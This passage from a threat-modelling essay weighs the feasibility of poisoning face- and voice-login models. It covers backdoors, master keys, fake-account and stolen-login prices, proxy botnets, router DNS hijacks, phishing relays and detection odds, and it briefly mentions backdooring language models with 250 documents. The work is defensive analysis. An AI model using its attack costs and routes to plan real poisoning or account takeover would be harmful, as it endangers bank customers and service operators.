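The result for VGG-M means that some of the apparent success at low rates did not come from poisoning. Another clean network, ECAPA, accepted the trigger for 64% of users. Guo, Chen and colleagues used a similarity threshold of 0.75 for every network, which may have been too lenient for these two. A service that chose a stricter threshold for its own network might have rejected the average voice.

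Another experiment varied the number of speakers in the attacker's collection and counted how many of 921 new users the trigger could impersonate. It could impersonate 201 users with 100 speakers, 245 with 200, 862 with 300, and all 921 with 400. A larger collection covers more kinds of voice, so each new user is more likely to resemble someone in it. The collection had ten recordings per speaker, so 15% of the audio from 400 speakers is roughly 600 recordings.

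The company in this experiment adapted its network using only the attacker's collection, with no honest speakers to dilute the poisoned audio. In a separate test on D-Vector, the attack stopped working when fewer than 75% of the speakers had poisoned audio. If that limit applied here, adding 134 honest speakers to the attacker's 400 would defeat the attack. VGG-M and ResNet-50 were much less sensitive to the share of speakers with poisoned audio, so a company couldn't rely on honest speakers to stop the attack without testing its own network.

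*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) describes an attack on chosen victims. The attacker looks for training speakers whose voices are close to the victims' and links a trigger to each of them. At login, the trigger makes the attacker sound like the training speaker, and so close to the victim. This avoids the difficulty of matching everyone, but the attacker has to know what the victims sound like.

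Kamel and colleagues list several other voice backdoors, published between 2022 and 2024. One replaces the speaker's voice in some recordings with a converted one and reached 99.94% success with 1% of the data poisoned. Its success dropped sharply when the voices at training and login didn't match. Another uses emotional speech as the trigger and reached up to 98.9% success with 5% to 10% of the data poisoned, depending on the emotion and the network. A third uses sounds between 18 and 22 kHz, too high for most people to hear, and needed less than 5% of the data poisoned. According to *MASTERKEY*, telephone networks carry only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 Hz, so this trigger would not work in a call to Ana's bank.

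The survey also describes an availability attack on a system that checks for the small pops of breath a live speaker makes. An attacker who added artificial pops to 20% of the training samples cut the system's accuracy from 69% to 14%. That share is far larger than the targeted attacks needed, as one would expect from an attack meant to cause errors for everyone.

### What each attack takes

The table compares the main attacks by what the attacker supplied and what access that required.

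| Attack | Poisoned samples | Access required | Accounts exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace enrolment photographs | 5 of 10 | The victim's connection during enrolment | One |
| Replace enrolment recordings | 5 of 10 | The victim's connection during enrolment | One |
| Shift a face template | Up to about 10 | The victim's sensor | One |
| Glasses backdoor | About 50 of 600,000 | The team that collects training photographs | One chosen identity |
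| Master key for faces | 1% of training pairs | Full control of training | All |
| Master key for voices | About 600 recordings, from 400 speakers | A collection that the company trains on | All 921 tested |

An attacker who wants only Ana's account has little reason to poison the shared model, because five recordings are enough to change her template even when the network is clean. But each additional victim requires another connection or another visit to a sensor. A master key requires much more access at the start, but it then opens any number of accounts without further poisoning.

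None of these attacks uses fake accounts. Fake accounts can't reach an existing user's template, and it is uncertain whether they could plant a master key in the shared model. Suppose a service trains its face-recognition network on users' photographs, ten from each account. It picks random pairs of photographs, half from the same account, labelled as matches, and half from different accounts, labelled as mismatches. The attacker opens fake accounts that each contain five photographs of himself and five of someone else.

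Each fake account contains 45 possible pairs, and 25 of them wrongly match the attacker with another person. Fake accounts must be 3.6% of all accounts for these false matches to make up 1% of all training pairs, as in the experiment by Guo, Tondi and Barni. At a service with 100 million users, that is 3.6 million fake accounts.

Even then the attack might fail, because the attacker's face also appears in the pairs from different accounts. Those pairs, about 1.8 for every false match, train the network not to match him with other people. A network that learned these proportions would put the chance of a match at 36%, below the 50% that Guo, Tondi and Barni's system requires. Using one photograph of the attacker and nine of someone else in each account would raise this only to about 50%, and would increase the share of fake accounts needed to 10%. Guo, Tondi and Barni avoided the problem by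 writing the labels themselves, which a user who only uploads photographs can't do.

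## What accounts, devices and training data cost

An attacker might need 3.6 million fake accounts to plant a master key at a service with 100 million users, and even then it might not work. Vendors openly sell the means of creating accounts in bulk, so that number may be less prohibitive than it looks. Researchers have recorded the vendors' prices.

### A confirmed phone number

Most online services text a code to anyone who opens an account, to check that a real phone is behind it. Vendors get around this with farms of thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers. The customer chooses a service and a country, pays for one *verification*, and receives the code sent to the vendor's number.

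The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index has tracked these prices since July 2024. Its researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and looked among the top ten for those that publish both prices and stock, according to its *Methodology*. A script collects both figures for each service in each country. At launch, the index covered 546 services, including online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, in 198 regions. Each average price gives more weight to offers with more verifications in stock.

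Verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The team published the data in *Science* in December 2025. Prices are higher in Japan and Australia because of the cost of SIM cards and rules on photo identification. The Russian price is out of date because vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications by September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others.

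Prices also vary between services. The global average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. The Jerusalem Post, citing the index's dashboard, reported a wider gap for US numbers, with prices of $0.08 for X and about $3 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, thinks stricter vetting by messaging apps may explain their higher prices. WhatsApp says it also screens users based on technical and behavioural signals.

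These are asking prices, and the cheapest verifications may not work. The researchers' attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference comes from virtual numbers, which many platforms block because they often carry data that marks them as business lines. If the buyer has to pay for failures, a $0.26 verification costs $1.24 per verified account at a 21% success rate and $0.29 at 90%. Weighting the averages by stock may also make them too low, because numbers that platforms reject are likely to stay on sale.

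### What the code leaves out

An SMS code gets the attacker a new, empty account. Before learning from an account, a service can also require a history, a separate network address or a face that passes an identity check, and each costs the attacker extra.

Accounts with a history are the hardest to price. *Chameleon Channels* (2025) counted 25,404 social media accounts for sale on the marketplace Fameswap, with asking prices that averaged about $14,400. The 1,590 sales with a disclosed price averaged about $730. Both figures are for accounts with audiences, and an attacker doesn't need an audience to poison a login system. A year-old account without an audience should cost much less, and an attacker can also open new accounts and wait for them to age.

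A thousand accounts that all connect from one network address are easy to spot. An attacker can avoid this by renting home internet connections from *residential proxy* services, so that each account seems to belong to a different household. *Kimwolf Botnet Campaign* gives advertised prices as low as $0.20 per gigabyte, or about $1,400 a month for unlimited traffic. If opening an account and uploading ten photographs takes 50 megabytes, the connection costs one cent per account at the lowest per-gigabyte price.

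An attacker who needs a person's face can hire someone. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where AI agents offer people money for tasks. Eight of the offers were for credential and account fraud, at a median of $13 per worker. Another four were for someone to stand in as an identity, at a median of $60 an hour. These figures are rough because there were so few offers, and workers may not have accepted the proposed pay.

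Accounts that have already passed an identity check cost more. DarkOwl's *What Is Your Data Worth?* lists prices for verified accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges: roughly $107 to $250 at Coinbase, $410 at Binance and up to $1,170 at Kraken. Coinbase accounts used to cost about $610, and DarkOwl attributes the fall to the growing trade in stolen logins.

### Stolen logins

Much of that trade begins with *infostealers*, malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and session tokens (which keep a browser logged in) from an infected computer. Criminals sell the data from each computer as a *log*. According to Rapid7's *Inside Russian Market* (2025), the leading marketplace for these logs offered more than 180,000 of them in the first half of 2025. A log typically cost around $10, although prices had ranged from $1 to $100 over the years, depending on the country and whether the logins were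 valid.

A log usually contains logins for several services, and buyers can search for logs that include a particular service. An attacker can therefore buy an account at a chosen service for about $10, well below the $100 that Mozaffari and colleagues assumed for a compromised client. But a stolen login doesn't let the attacker run code on the owner's phone, as model poisoning requires. It may not give access to the template either, if the service asks for the owner's face or a PIN before it accepts new samples.

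SOCRadar's *Dark Web Price Index 2026* (2026) lists bank logins at $200 to $500. That price presumably reflects the money in the account, so an attacker who only wants to alter what the bank's system learns still has to outbid thieves who want to empty it. DarkOwl and SOCRadar both sell monitoring of criminal markets, so they have some interest in making these markets look important. Their figures are also asking prices.

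### Networks of hijacked devices

Many of the home connections for rent belong to people who don't know that their devices relay traffic for strangers. One of the largest such networks, 911 S5, spread through free VPN programs and pirated software. According to an indictment described in the U.S. Justice Department's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation*, millions of Windows computers, with more than 19 million network addresses, were infected between 2014 and 2022. The operator allegedly earned about $99 million by selling access to them between 2018 and July 2022.

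More recent networks consist largely of cheap television boxes running Android. Researchers observed 74,000 devices in the first version of a network called BADBOX, found in 2023, and more than 10 million in BADBOX 2.0 in 2025 (Zorz, 2026, *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet*). Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) also gives a figure of over 10 million. In March 2026, US prosecutors said four other networks, including Kimwolf, had more than 3 million devices in total (U.S. Justice Department, *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*).

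Google, which disrupted the networks, published two further estimates. *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) put the proxy network NetNut at 2 million devices or more in July. In November, *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reported over 1.3 million television boxes in a network that the manufacturer had built into them. A researcher who helped with that investigation called the figure "highly conservative", according to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026).

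Counts of network addresses can greatly exaggerate the number of devices, because a home's address changes over time. Kimwolf had about 2 million devices but roughly 12 million addresses, according to SecurityWeek's *Kimwolf Android Botnet Grows Through Residential Proxy Networks*. Adding up the device counts of different networks would also exaggerate the total, because the same device can be counted more than once. Google found NetNut components made for BADBOX 2.0, and proxy companies that lose devices buy capacity from their competitors.

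Even so, 0.1% of a billion devices is 1 million, and each of the recent counts above exceeds that. BADBOX 2.0 alone would be 1%. *Back to the Drawing Board* treated 0.1% as the most that an attacker could realistically control for data poisoning, so criminals already control more devices than that limit. But most of these devices are the wrong kind. A television box rarely runs its owner's banking app, and it would not normally hold photographs or recordings that the owner sent to a bank.

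### What a relay gives an attacker

An attacker who rents a relay can send traffic from someone else's home IP address, which makes fake accounts and stolen logins look more ordinary. The relay doesn't give the attacker the homeowner's accounts or any control over the data on their phone. Making one browser look common in the Telenor data would take 316,000 extra logins. With a network of 2 million relays, each login could come from a different household, but the attacker would still need accounts to log in to.

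The fraud committed through 911 S5 suggests that using home internet addresses can work at scale. The US government estimates that 560,000 fraudulent unemployment insurance claims came from the service's addresses, with confirmed losses above $5.9 billion. But a home address doesn't guarantee success. Customers of 911 S5 placed about 2,525 fraudulent orders worth $5.5 million at a shop for the US military, but card-fraud systems and investigators kept the actual loss to about $254,000.

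Some networks let their operators do much more than relay traffic. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026) reports that the XCPE malware could install apps silently, run commands, capture the screen and inject keystrokes, and that its operators took account information from the boxes. An attacker with this control could install an app that uses federated learning and run a fake client on each box. The manufacturer also got its boxes through Google's certification tests by loading the malware only after the first start. A server that accepts any certified Android device might therefore accept these boxes, but it would not if it required a phone.

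Google warns that an attacker can also use a relay to reach other private devices on the same home network. Reaching the router or the victim's phone may get the attacker close to real learning data, but each household requires a separate break-in.

### Training data from expired websites

Some training data costs far less than an account. The best-known estimate comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, so anyone training on them has to download the images. If a website's domain name has expired since the list was made, whoever buys the name can put different images at the old addresses.

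Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a dataset of 400 million images for about $60. That is 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. Some of the datasets they examined were face datasets for training recognition systems, so an attacker could in principle have used the same method to poison a shared login model.

They recommended that publishers list a *cryptographic hash* of each image, a short code that changes if the file does. Downloaders can then reject any image altered since, although this also discards images that a website has merely resized. LAION withdrew its 400-million-image dataset in December 2023 for a different reason, after Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a larger LAION collection. The $60 is therefore a historical price for that dataset.

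Newer evidence suggests that 40,000 images is far more than some attacks need. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models with 250 documents, and one expired website might have supplied that many. But buying old domains doesn't help against a service that trains only on what its own users send, so the attacker needs accounts instead.

### The bill at a service with 100 million accounts

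Compromised accounts are already among the 100 million, so 5% of them is simply 5 million. Fake accounts increase the total, so to make up a share *f* of it the attacker needs

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\times 100\text{ million}$$

fake accounts. That is 5.26 million for 5%, and for 50% it is another 100 million, one for every real account.

The table prices two kinds of fake account and two kinds of compromised account, on these assumptions:

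- A basic fake account costs $0.30. This covers a US verification at $0.26, one failure in ten, and one cent for a home connection. The phone is simulated and costs nothing.
- A fake account opened by a hired person costs $13.
- An ordinary stolen login costs $10, and the attacker uses one account from each log.
- A stolen bank login costs $350, the middle of SOCRadar's range.
- Prices stay the same for large orders, every login works, and the service blocks no accounts after they open.

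| Accounts controlled | Basic fake | Fake, hired person | Stolen login | Stolen bank login |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 59 | $18 | $770 | $590 | $21,000 |
| 0.1% | $30,000 | $1.3 million | $1 million | $35 million |
| 5% | $1.6 million | $68 million | $50 million | $1.75 billion |
| 50% | $30 million | $1.3 billion | $500 million | $17.5 billion |

The 59 in the first row comes from Li and colleagues' experiment, in which the attacker had access to the training database. The row shows what accounts would cost if an attack through them needed a fixed number of accounts, about 59.

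Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each affects the total.

| Assumption | Range | Highest cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|---:|
| The attack needs a fixed count or a fixed share | 59 accounts or 5% | about 85,000 |
| Type of account | Basic fake or stolen bank login | about 1,200 |
| Country of the phone number | Russia or Japan | about 55 |
| Success rate of verifications | 90% or 21% | about 4 |

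The largest uncertainty in the cost of poisoning a shared model is whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned accounts or on their share. This matters far more than any price, and better market data would not resolve it because it depends on how the model learns. The type of account is the next most important factor, and the operator has some control over it. If a service learns only from accounts that have passed an identity check, an attacker may have to pay $13 or more per account instead of $0.30.

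Li and colleagues argued that controlling a large share of accounts takes significant resources. That is true of compromised accounts, since using them to control 5% of accounts would cost $50 million or more. The argument is much less convincing for basic fake accounts, which would cost $1.6 million, less than 2% of what the operator of 911 S5 allegedly earned. It is unclear whether anyone could buy that many accounts at one service.

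Demand already affects the price of verifications. In the month before national elections, the average price rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, and an order for millions would probably raise it more. Phone numbers may also run out. In October 2025, European police seized more than 40,000 active SIM cards from a network behind over 49 million fake accounts, according to ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* (2025). Those accounts, almost half as many as the fake accounts in the bottom row, were spread over social media and communications platforms, and one SIM card can verify accounts at hundreds of services. If a service accepts each number only once, the 40,000 cards could open only 40,000 accounts there, and reaching 5% would take about 130 times as many cards.

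Stolen logins run out sooner. The marketplace that Rapid7 studied offered about 30,000 logs a month, so getting 0.1% of the service's accounts would take more than three months of its entire stock, even if every log contained a working login for the service. Flare's *2026 State of Enterprise Infostealer Identity Exposure* covers a much larger supply of 18.7 million logs, collected between January and November 2025. To get 5% of the accounts, the attacker would need a working login for the service in more than a quarter of those logs. Even with one from every log, the attacker would have less than two fifths of the 50 million logins needed for 50%.

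## Interception of users' communications

An attacker who can't buy enough accounts could instead change what real users send. Cole et al. and Li et al. both imagine an attacker doing this from the victim's home router.

### What an attacker on the route can do

Ana's recordings pass through her router, her internet provider and several other networks before they reach the bank. If she sends them unencrypted, anyone who controls one of these points can replace, add or drop recordings. If she sends ten and an attacker replaces five, half of her template comes from the attacker. If the attacker adds five instead, the share is a third, and the bank may question why it received 15. Dropping a few of her recordings usually just makes the template less accurate, but dropping can do much more damage to a shared model.

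The attacker can also change what the service sends back. Cole and colleagues consider a service that returns the enrolment photographs for the user to check. An attacker who is still on the connection can remove the false photographs from the reply, so the user approves a set that looks right. The user may be unable to check later, because most face-recognition services keep only the numbers they computed from the photographs.

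HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, prevents most of this. When Ana's phone connects, the bank's server sends a *certificate*, signed by an organisation her phone already trusts, confirming that a cryptographic key belongs to the bank's web address. The server proves that it holds the matching secret key, and the two sides agree on new keys for the session. They then encrypt everything they send and attach a check value to each piece. If anyone alters a piece, the check fails and the connection ends.

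An attacker on the route can copy the certificate, which is public, but doesn't have the secret key. To read or change Ana's recordings, the attacker has to present a different certificate, which her phone will reject as invalid for the bank. The attacker can still see that she is communicating with the bank and block the traffic.

HTTPS now protects almost all web browsing. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page loads using HTTPS in Chrome reached 95–99% around 2020 and has changed little since. Many of the other page loads are for private addresses, such as a router's settings page. For public sites, the HTTPS share was about 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac.

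An attacker can still use a single unencrypted page to redirect a browser. Chrome's developers therefore planned to ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS, starting in October 2026. Firefox has tried HTTPS first since March 2025, but it uses an unencrypted connection if that fails. Mozilla's *HTTPS-First in Firefox 136* (2025) says that this does not protect against an active attacker, who can presumably make the first attempt fail.

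Browsers often let people dismiss a certificate warning. A site can remove that option with HTTP Strict Transport Security, a policy that makes browsers refuse any invalid certificate. In a phone app, a connection with an invalid certificate usually fails unless the developer has switched off the check. Some apps also use *certificate pinning*, accepting only keys the developer chose in advance. If Ana enrols through her bank's app, she probably won't have a warning to dismiss.

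Web certificates don't protect an ordinary phone call, so if Ana enrols her voice by calling the bank, she depends on the security of the telephone network. An attacker who diverts the bank's own traffic may also be able to obtain a genuine certificate in the bank's name, because the organisations that issue certificates check who controls a web address by connecting to it. They now check from several places on the internet, which makes them harder to fool.

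### The assumption in the face and voice papers

Both papers note that encryption is an obstacle but say that the attacker can trick the victim into accepting a false certificate. Cole and colleagues cite a 2020 security review that found flaws in popular home routers. Li and colleagues cite recent attacks on Wi-Fi, including one that they say affects every protected network. They think the average person probably can't avoid such attacks.

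A weak router or Wi-Fi network only puts the attacker on the route between the phone and the service. Wi-Fi encryption protects traffic between the phone and the router, while HTTPS protects it all the way to the service. An attacker who breaks the Wi-Fi encryption still has to get past HTTPS, so the attack depends on the user accepting the false certificate. Neither paper tested how often people accept one.

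Neither paper altered a live connection either. Both swapped files in research datasets, and the BioID trial involved no interception. The chance that a real attack succeeds is roughly a product of four probabilities:

$$P=P_{\text{route}}\times P_{\text{enrolment}}\times P_{\text{certificate}}\times P_{\text{template}}$$

The attack succeeds only if the attacker gets onto the victim's connection, the victim enrols while the attacker is there, the victim accepts the false certificate, and the altered template then accepts the attacker. The experiments measured only the chance of the last step, which was between 88% and 99.7% for voices. If one victim in ten accepted the certificate, an attacker who was present at every enrolment would succeed at most 10% of the time.

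### Router hijacks in 2025 and 2026

The papers are right that attackers can take over home routers. In most recent cases, attackers changed the router's settings for DNS, the system that translates a web address into the numerical address of a server. Every phone and computer in the home then looks up sites through the attacker's server.

The best-documented campaign is by Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group. Microsoft's *SOHO router compromise leads to DNS hijacking and adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (2026) identified more than 200 affected organisations and 5,000 consumer devices. The network operator Lumen counted 290,000 internet addresses that contacted the group's DNS servers at least once in a month, 40,000 at least five times and 18,000 at least ten times. The lowest count is probably the best estimate of the number of hijacked networks, since a single request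 is weak evidence.

For most lookups, the group's servers gave the correct answer. For a few chosen targets and sites, they gave a false one that sent the user to a relay, a server that passed traffic between the user and the real service. The relay presented an invalid certificate. Microsoft, Lumen and the FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) all report that the attackers could read the traffic only if the user ignored the certificate warning. Some users evidently did, because the FBI lists passwords, login tokens and emails among the stolen data. None of the three reports gives the share of users who ignored it.

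Lumen also saw a relay connect to a national identity platform in a European country, which suggests that the group was interested in login systems. But the group was stealing information, and none of the three reports describes anyone altering a face or voice enrolment.

Other campaigns were larger but cruder. In China, hijacked routers with weak administrator passwords sent people to gambling, pornography and phishing pages. At its peak, the hijacking affected more than 700,000 internet addresses a day, according to IntelFusions' *Router DNS hijacks hit up to 700,000 Chinese IPs a day* (2026). A browser that insisted on HTTPS would have shown an error instead of a gambling page, so the attackers presumably caught connections that began without encryption, or people who dismissed the warning. In Russia, fraudsters used hacked routers to send people to fake copies of the state services site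 Gosuslugi, according to CNews' *Хакеры наловчились взламывать домашние роутеры россиян, чтобы отправить их на фальшивые «Госуслуги»* (2026).

### Waiting for people to enrol

Even with a hijacked router, an attacker has to wait for someone in the household to enrol. The expected number of altered enrolments is

$$R\times T\times e\times c$$

where $R$ is the number of routers, $T$ is the number of months, $e$ is the share of households that enrol each month, and $c$ is the share of people who accept the false certificate. Suppose that 2% of households enrol in a given service each month. An attacker with 10,000 hijacked routers would then encounter about 200 enrolments a month. If everyone accepted the certificate, altering 5 million accounts would take 250 million router-months.

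The table applies this to a service with 100 million accounts. The 2% and the one in ten are illustrative, not measurements.

| Accounts altered | Router-months if everyone accepts | Routers for one year if everyone accepts | Routers for one year if one in ten accepts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 59 | 2,950 | 250 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 5 million | 420,000 | 4.2 million |
| 5% | 250 million | 21 million | 210 million |
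| 50% | 2.5 billion | 210 million | 2.1 billion |

By this calculation, the 18,000 addresses in Lumen's strictest count would give an attacker about 4,300 altered accounts a year if everyone accepted the certificate, and 430 if one person in ten did. If each of the 700,000 Chinese addresses were a separate router, the attacker would get 168,000 altered accounts a year at the first acceptance rate and 16,800 at the second. All of these figures are below 1% of the accounts at a service this size.

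An attacker who waits longer needs fewer routers, but only down to a minimum. If each household enrols once, altering 5 million accounts requires at least 5 million routers, and those households would take 50 months to enrol. If only one person in ten accepts the certificate, the minimum rises to 50 million routers. About 45 million people would then see a warning and turn back, and any of them could report it.

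An attacker might find that many devices more easily than the router campaigns suggest. China's national cybersecurity response team suspects that the attackers there first compromised another device in the home, then used the weak password to get into the router. Each of the 10 million or more devices in the BADBOX 2.0 network could give an attacker similar access to a router. Ten million hijacked routers would carry 200,000 enrolments a month, enough to alter 5 million accounts in about two years, but only if everyone accepted the false certificate and every household's router had a weak password.

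An attacker who wants only Ana's account must also be intercepting her communications when she enrolls. If she has a 2% chance of enrolling each month, the attacker would have to wait almost three years for a 50% chance of catching her enrollment. The wait is much shorter if the attacker knows when she will sign up. Cole and colleagues point out that users may also send new photographs when they update an account, which gives the attacker more opportunities.

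### Dropping messages without reading them

An attacker who only blocks traffic doesn't need a false certificate. *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies how much blocking traffic can harm a shared model. The paper's attacker wants the model to fail on one kind of input and work normally on everything else. The traffic is encrypted, so the attacker can see which clients take part in a round but not what they send. The attacker also joins as an ordinary client and so receives the shared model after each round.

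This is enough to estimate which clients matter most. The attacker measures the model's error on the chosen kind of input before and after each round, and credits any improvement to every client that took part. The score of client $j$ is its average credit:

$$s_j=\frac{1}{|T_j|}\sum_{t\in T_j}\left[\ell(f_{t-1})-\ell(f_t)\right]$$

Here $T_j$ is the set of rounds in which the client took part, $f_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, and $\ell$ is its error on the chosen kind of input. In any one round, some clients get credit they don't deserve, but over many rounds the useful ones tend to score higher. After 30 rounds, the attacker starts blocking the clients with the highest scores.

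Severi and colleagues simulated 60 clients for two of the tasks and 100 for the third, with 10 clients in each round. In each case in the table, 15 clients held examples of the chosen kind. The table shows the model's accuracy on that kind of input after training.

| Task | No clients blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked | 15 blocked | 15 blocked at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Encyclopaedia articles | 53% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 45% |
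| Pictures of clothing | 55% | 38% | 13% | 1% | 50% |
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 78% | 76% | 71% | 82% |

The attack relies on choosing the right clients. After 30 rounds, the attacker had identified about 10 of the 15 useful clients for the articles and 9 for the clothing, but fewer than 5 for the digits, where the attack did little harm. Overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so an operator watching that figure might not notice the attack.

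The attacker doesn't have to observe every client. In a test on clothing, an attacker who could observe only 20 of the 60 clients cut accuracy on the chosen kind of clothing by about 44% of its original value. Blocking clients can also make poisoning more effective. A test on digits used no encryption and limited the size of each client's change. Accuracy on the chosen digit fell from 80% to 59% when the attacker blocked seven clients, to 66% when seven malicious clients sent poisoned changes, and to 40% when the attacker did both.

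The server can use the same scores to protect itself by picking the most useful clients twice as often. In one test on articles, dropping clients' messages reduced accuracy from 87% to 17%, but accuracy reached 96% with this defence. The operator has to know which kind of input to protect and have examples of it.

The method would be hard to use against individual users of a large service. With 60 clients and 10 per round, each client takes part in about five of the first 30 rounds, so the attacker can average several observations of each one. If a service with 100 million users picks 5,000 of them in each of 1,000 rounds, the average user takes part 0.05 times, so the attacker would learn almost nothing about any one user.

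Blocking a whole group could still work if its members share a network. In an example from Severi and colleagues, a government wants a keyboard to predict a minority language badly, and most of the language's speakers live in one region. The same approach might leave a voice-login system with few recordings of one dialect, making it less accurate for those speakers, but it would not give the attacker access to a chosen account.

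Some research assumes that attackers can also read users' traffic. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers with different amounts of information. The best-informed attacker intercepts the reports that honest clients send to the server and uses them to design poisoned ones. The paper calls this a common assumption but doesn't explain how the attacker gets past encryption. It also tests attackers without this information, and those tests are more relevant to a service that encrypts its traffic properly.

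### Routes that reach more people

A fake sign-in page avoids the certificate problem. Ana follows a link to a site that looks like her bank's but has a slightly different address. The fake site has a valid certificate for its own address, so her browser shows no warning. It relays everything she enters to the real bank and passes the bank's replies to her. Both connections are encrypted, but they end at the attacker's server, which can read, replace, add or drop anything. If Ana enrols through the page, the attacker can mix other recordings in with hers.

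The attacker also no longer has to wait for Ana to enrol. A relay passes on the one-time code she types in, and can keep the session token the bank then issues. Krebs on Security (2026) notes that Forest Blizzard could use its tokens to get into accounts directly because users had already completed the extra login step. With a token, an attacker can log in as Ana from another device and try to add a new face or voice. Whether this works depends on what the bank asks for before it changes a template.

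An attacker can use one page against any number of victims and send the link at any time, but must still fool each person. *Passkeys*, which replace passwords, make this much harder because the user's device will use each one only at the web address it was created for. Microsoft recommends them in its advice on the router campaign.

An attacker can also falsify the camera or microphone input on their own device. An app that asks for a face normally accepts whatever picture the device's software supplies, so an attacker who controls the device can supply a stored or computer-generated video. HTTPS doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that the service receives exactly what the device sent. The service would need other evidence that the picture came from a real camera and a live person, for example from checks on the device or a dedicated sensor that ordinary software can't imitate.

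False input could make fake accounts much cheaper, because an attacker who can generate faces doesn't have to pay a person $13 to open each one. Voices are no harder to fake. Li and colleagues used a public voice-cloning program to imitate users and put five cloned recordings alongside five real ones in 5% of accounts. The network recognised the clones 95.3% of the time and the real recordings 95.6% of the time, although separate software for detecting artificial voices caught most of the clones.

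Interception could also remove the need to visit the victim in the attack with coloured glasses. If a web service accepts faces from any device and updates its templates after each login, an attacker could send the altered faces from home. Lovisotto and colleagues did not test this version. If a phone stores its templates only on the device, as Apple's phones do, the attacker would still need the phone.

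An attacker can reach the most users at a single point through which many users' data passes, and some of these points are in the network. In July 2026, Palmer's *Hotel Wi-Fi Routers Compromised to Steal Corporate Login Credentials* reported a spying campaign against hotels, where one router serves many guests. In October, China's response team described attackers who used a single network to announce false internet routes, which drew in part of the country's traffic and sent users in several provinces to gambling sites (每日经济新闻, *多省份用户访问异常跳转至博彩网站 最新调查报告公布*, 2026). Someone in such a position can block a great deal of traffic, but can't alter an encrypted enrolment without a certificate that the user's device accepts.

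An attacker who reaches the recordings before the phone encrypts them or after the service decrypts them needs no false certificate. The attacker could be in third-party software used by many apps, on the bank's own server, or at a company that checks faces for many banks. If the service has 100 million customer households and 2% of them enrol each month, an attacker at the point where all enrolments arrive encounters 2 million a month, as many as one who hijacked 100 million routers. At that rate, reaching 5 million accounts takes two and a half months.

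Li and colleagues' argument that interception raises the risk of capture is weakest here, because the attacker breaks in once instead of intercepting millions of connections. Putting the same voice into 5 million templates would create a pattern that the operator could look for. An intruder with this much access might also be able to read or change the accounts directly. But poisoned templates would keep letting the attacker in after the break-in ended, until the affected users enrolled again.

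## How likely the attack is to be noticed

Li and colleagues argue that an attacker who intercepts more connections runs a greater risk of being caught. If each of $k$ attacked accounts independently has the same chance $q$ of exposing the attack, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-q)^k$. If $q$ is 0.1%, that chance is about 6% for 59 accounts, 50% for 693 and 63% for 1,000. To attack 5 million accounts with a better than even chance of staying hidden, an attacker needs a $q$ below about one in 7 million.

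Failed attempts also raise the risk of being noticed. Suppose that one person in ten accepts a false certificate. An attacker who alters 59 accounts on home connections then shows a warning to about 590 people, of whom 531 turn back. If each of the 590 has a 0.1% chance of raising the alarm, the risk that at least one does is 45%, compared with 6% if only the 59 are counted.

### Why the accounts are not independent

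The formula overstates the risk of exposure when the same chance event affects every account. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the attack leaves no trace anyone checks for, and a 10% chance that it leaves one that gives each account a 1% chance of being exposed. The average chance per account is still 0.1%, but an attack involving 1,000 accounts now has only a 10% chance of exposure, and so does one involving 10,000. A break-in at the training database is an extreme case, because the risk comes from the intrusion and hardly depends on how many recordings the intruder relabels.

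The formula understates the risk of detection when a service compares accounts with each other. A group of 59 accounts contains 1,711 pairs, and a group of 1,000 contains 499,500. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the group, the risk is 0.2% with 59 accounts, 39% with 1,000 and close to certainty with 10,000. The operator can then use whatever the pair has in common, such as a network address, to find the rest.

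Someone also has to recognise the attack as poisoning. Cole and colleagues point out that victims of mixed enrolment can still log in normally, so they may notice nothing until the attacker does harm. A customer who finds a strange payment will probably report fraud, and the bank may change her password without examining her template.

### Accuracy as an alarm

A targeted attack barely changes overall accuracy. In tests by Li and colleagues, Deep Speaker's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.2% when 5% of the training speakers were poisoned. That drop is slightly larger than the one with 10% poisoned, so chance probably explains part of it. On a noisier set of recordings, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points for Deep Speaker and 0.8 for VGG.

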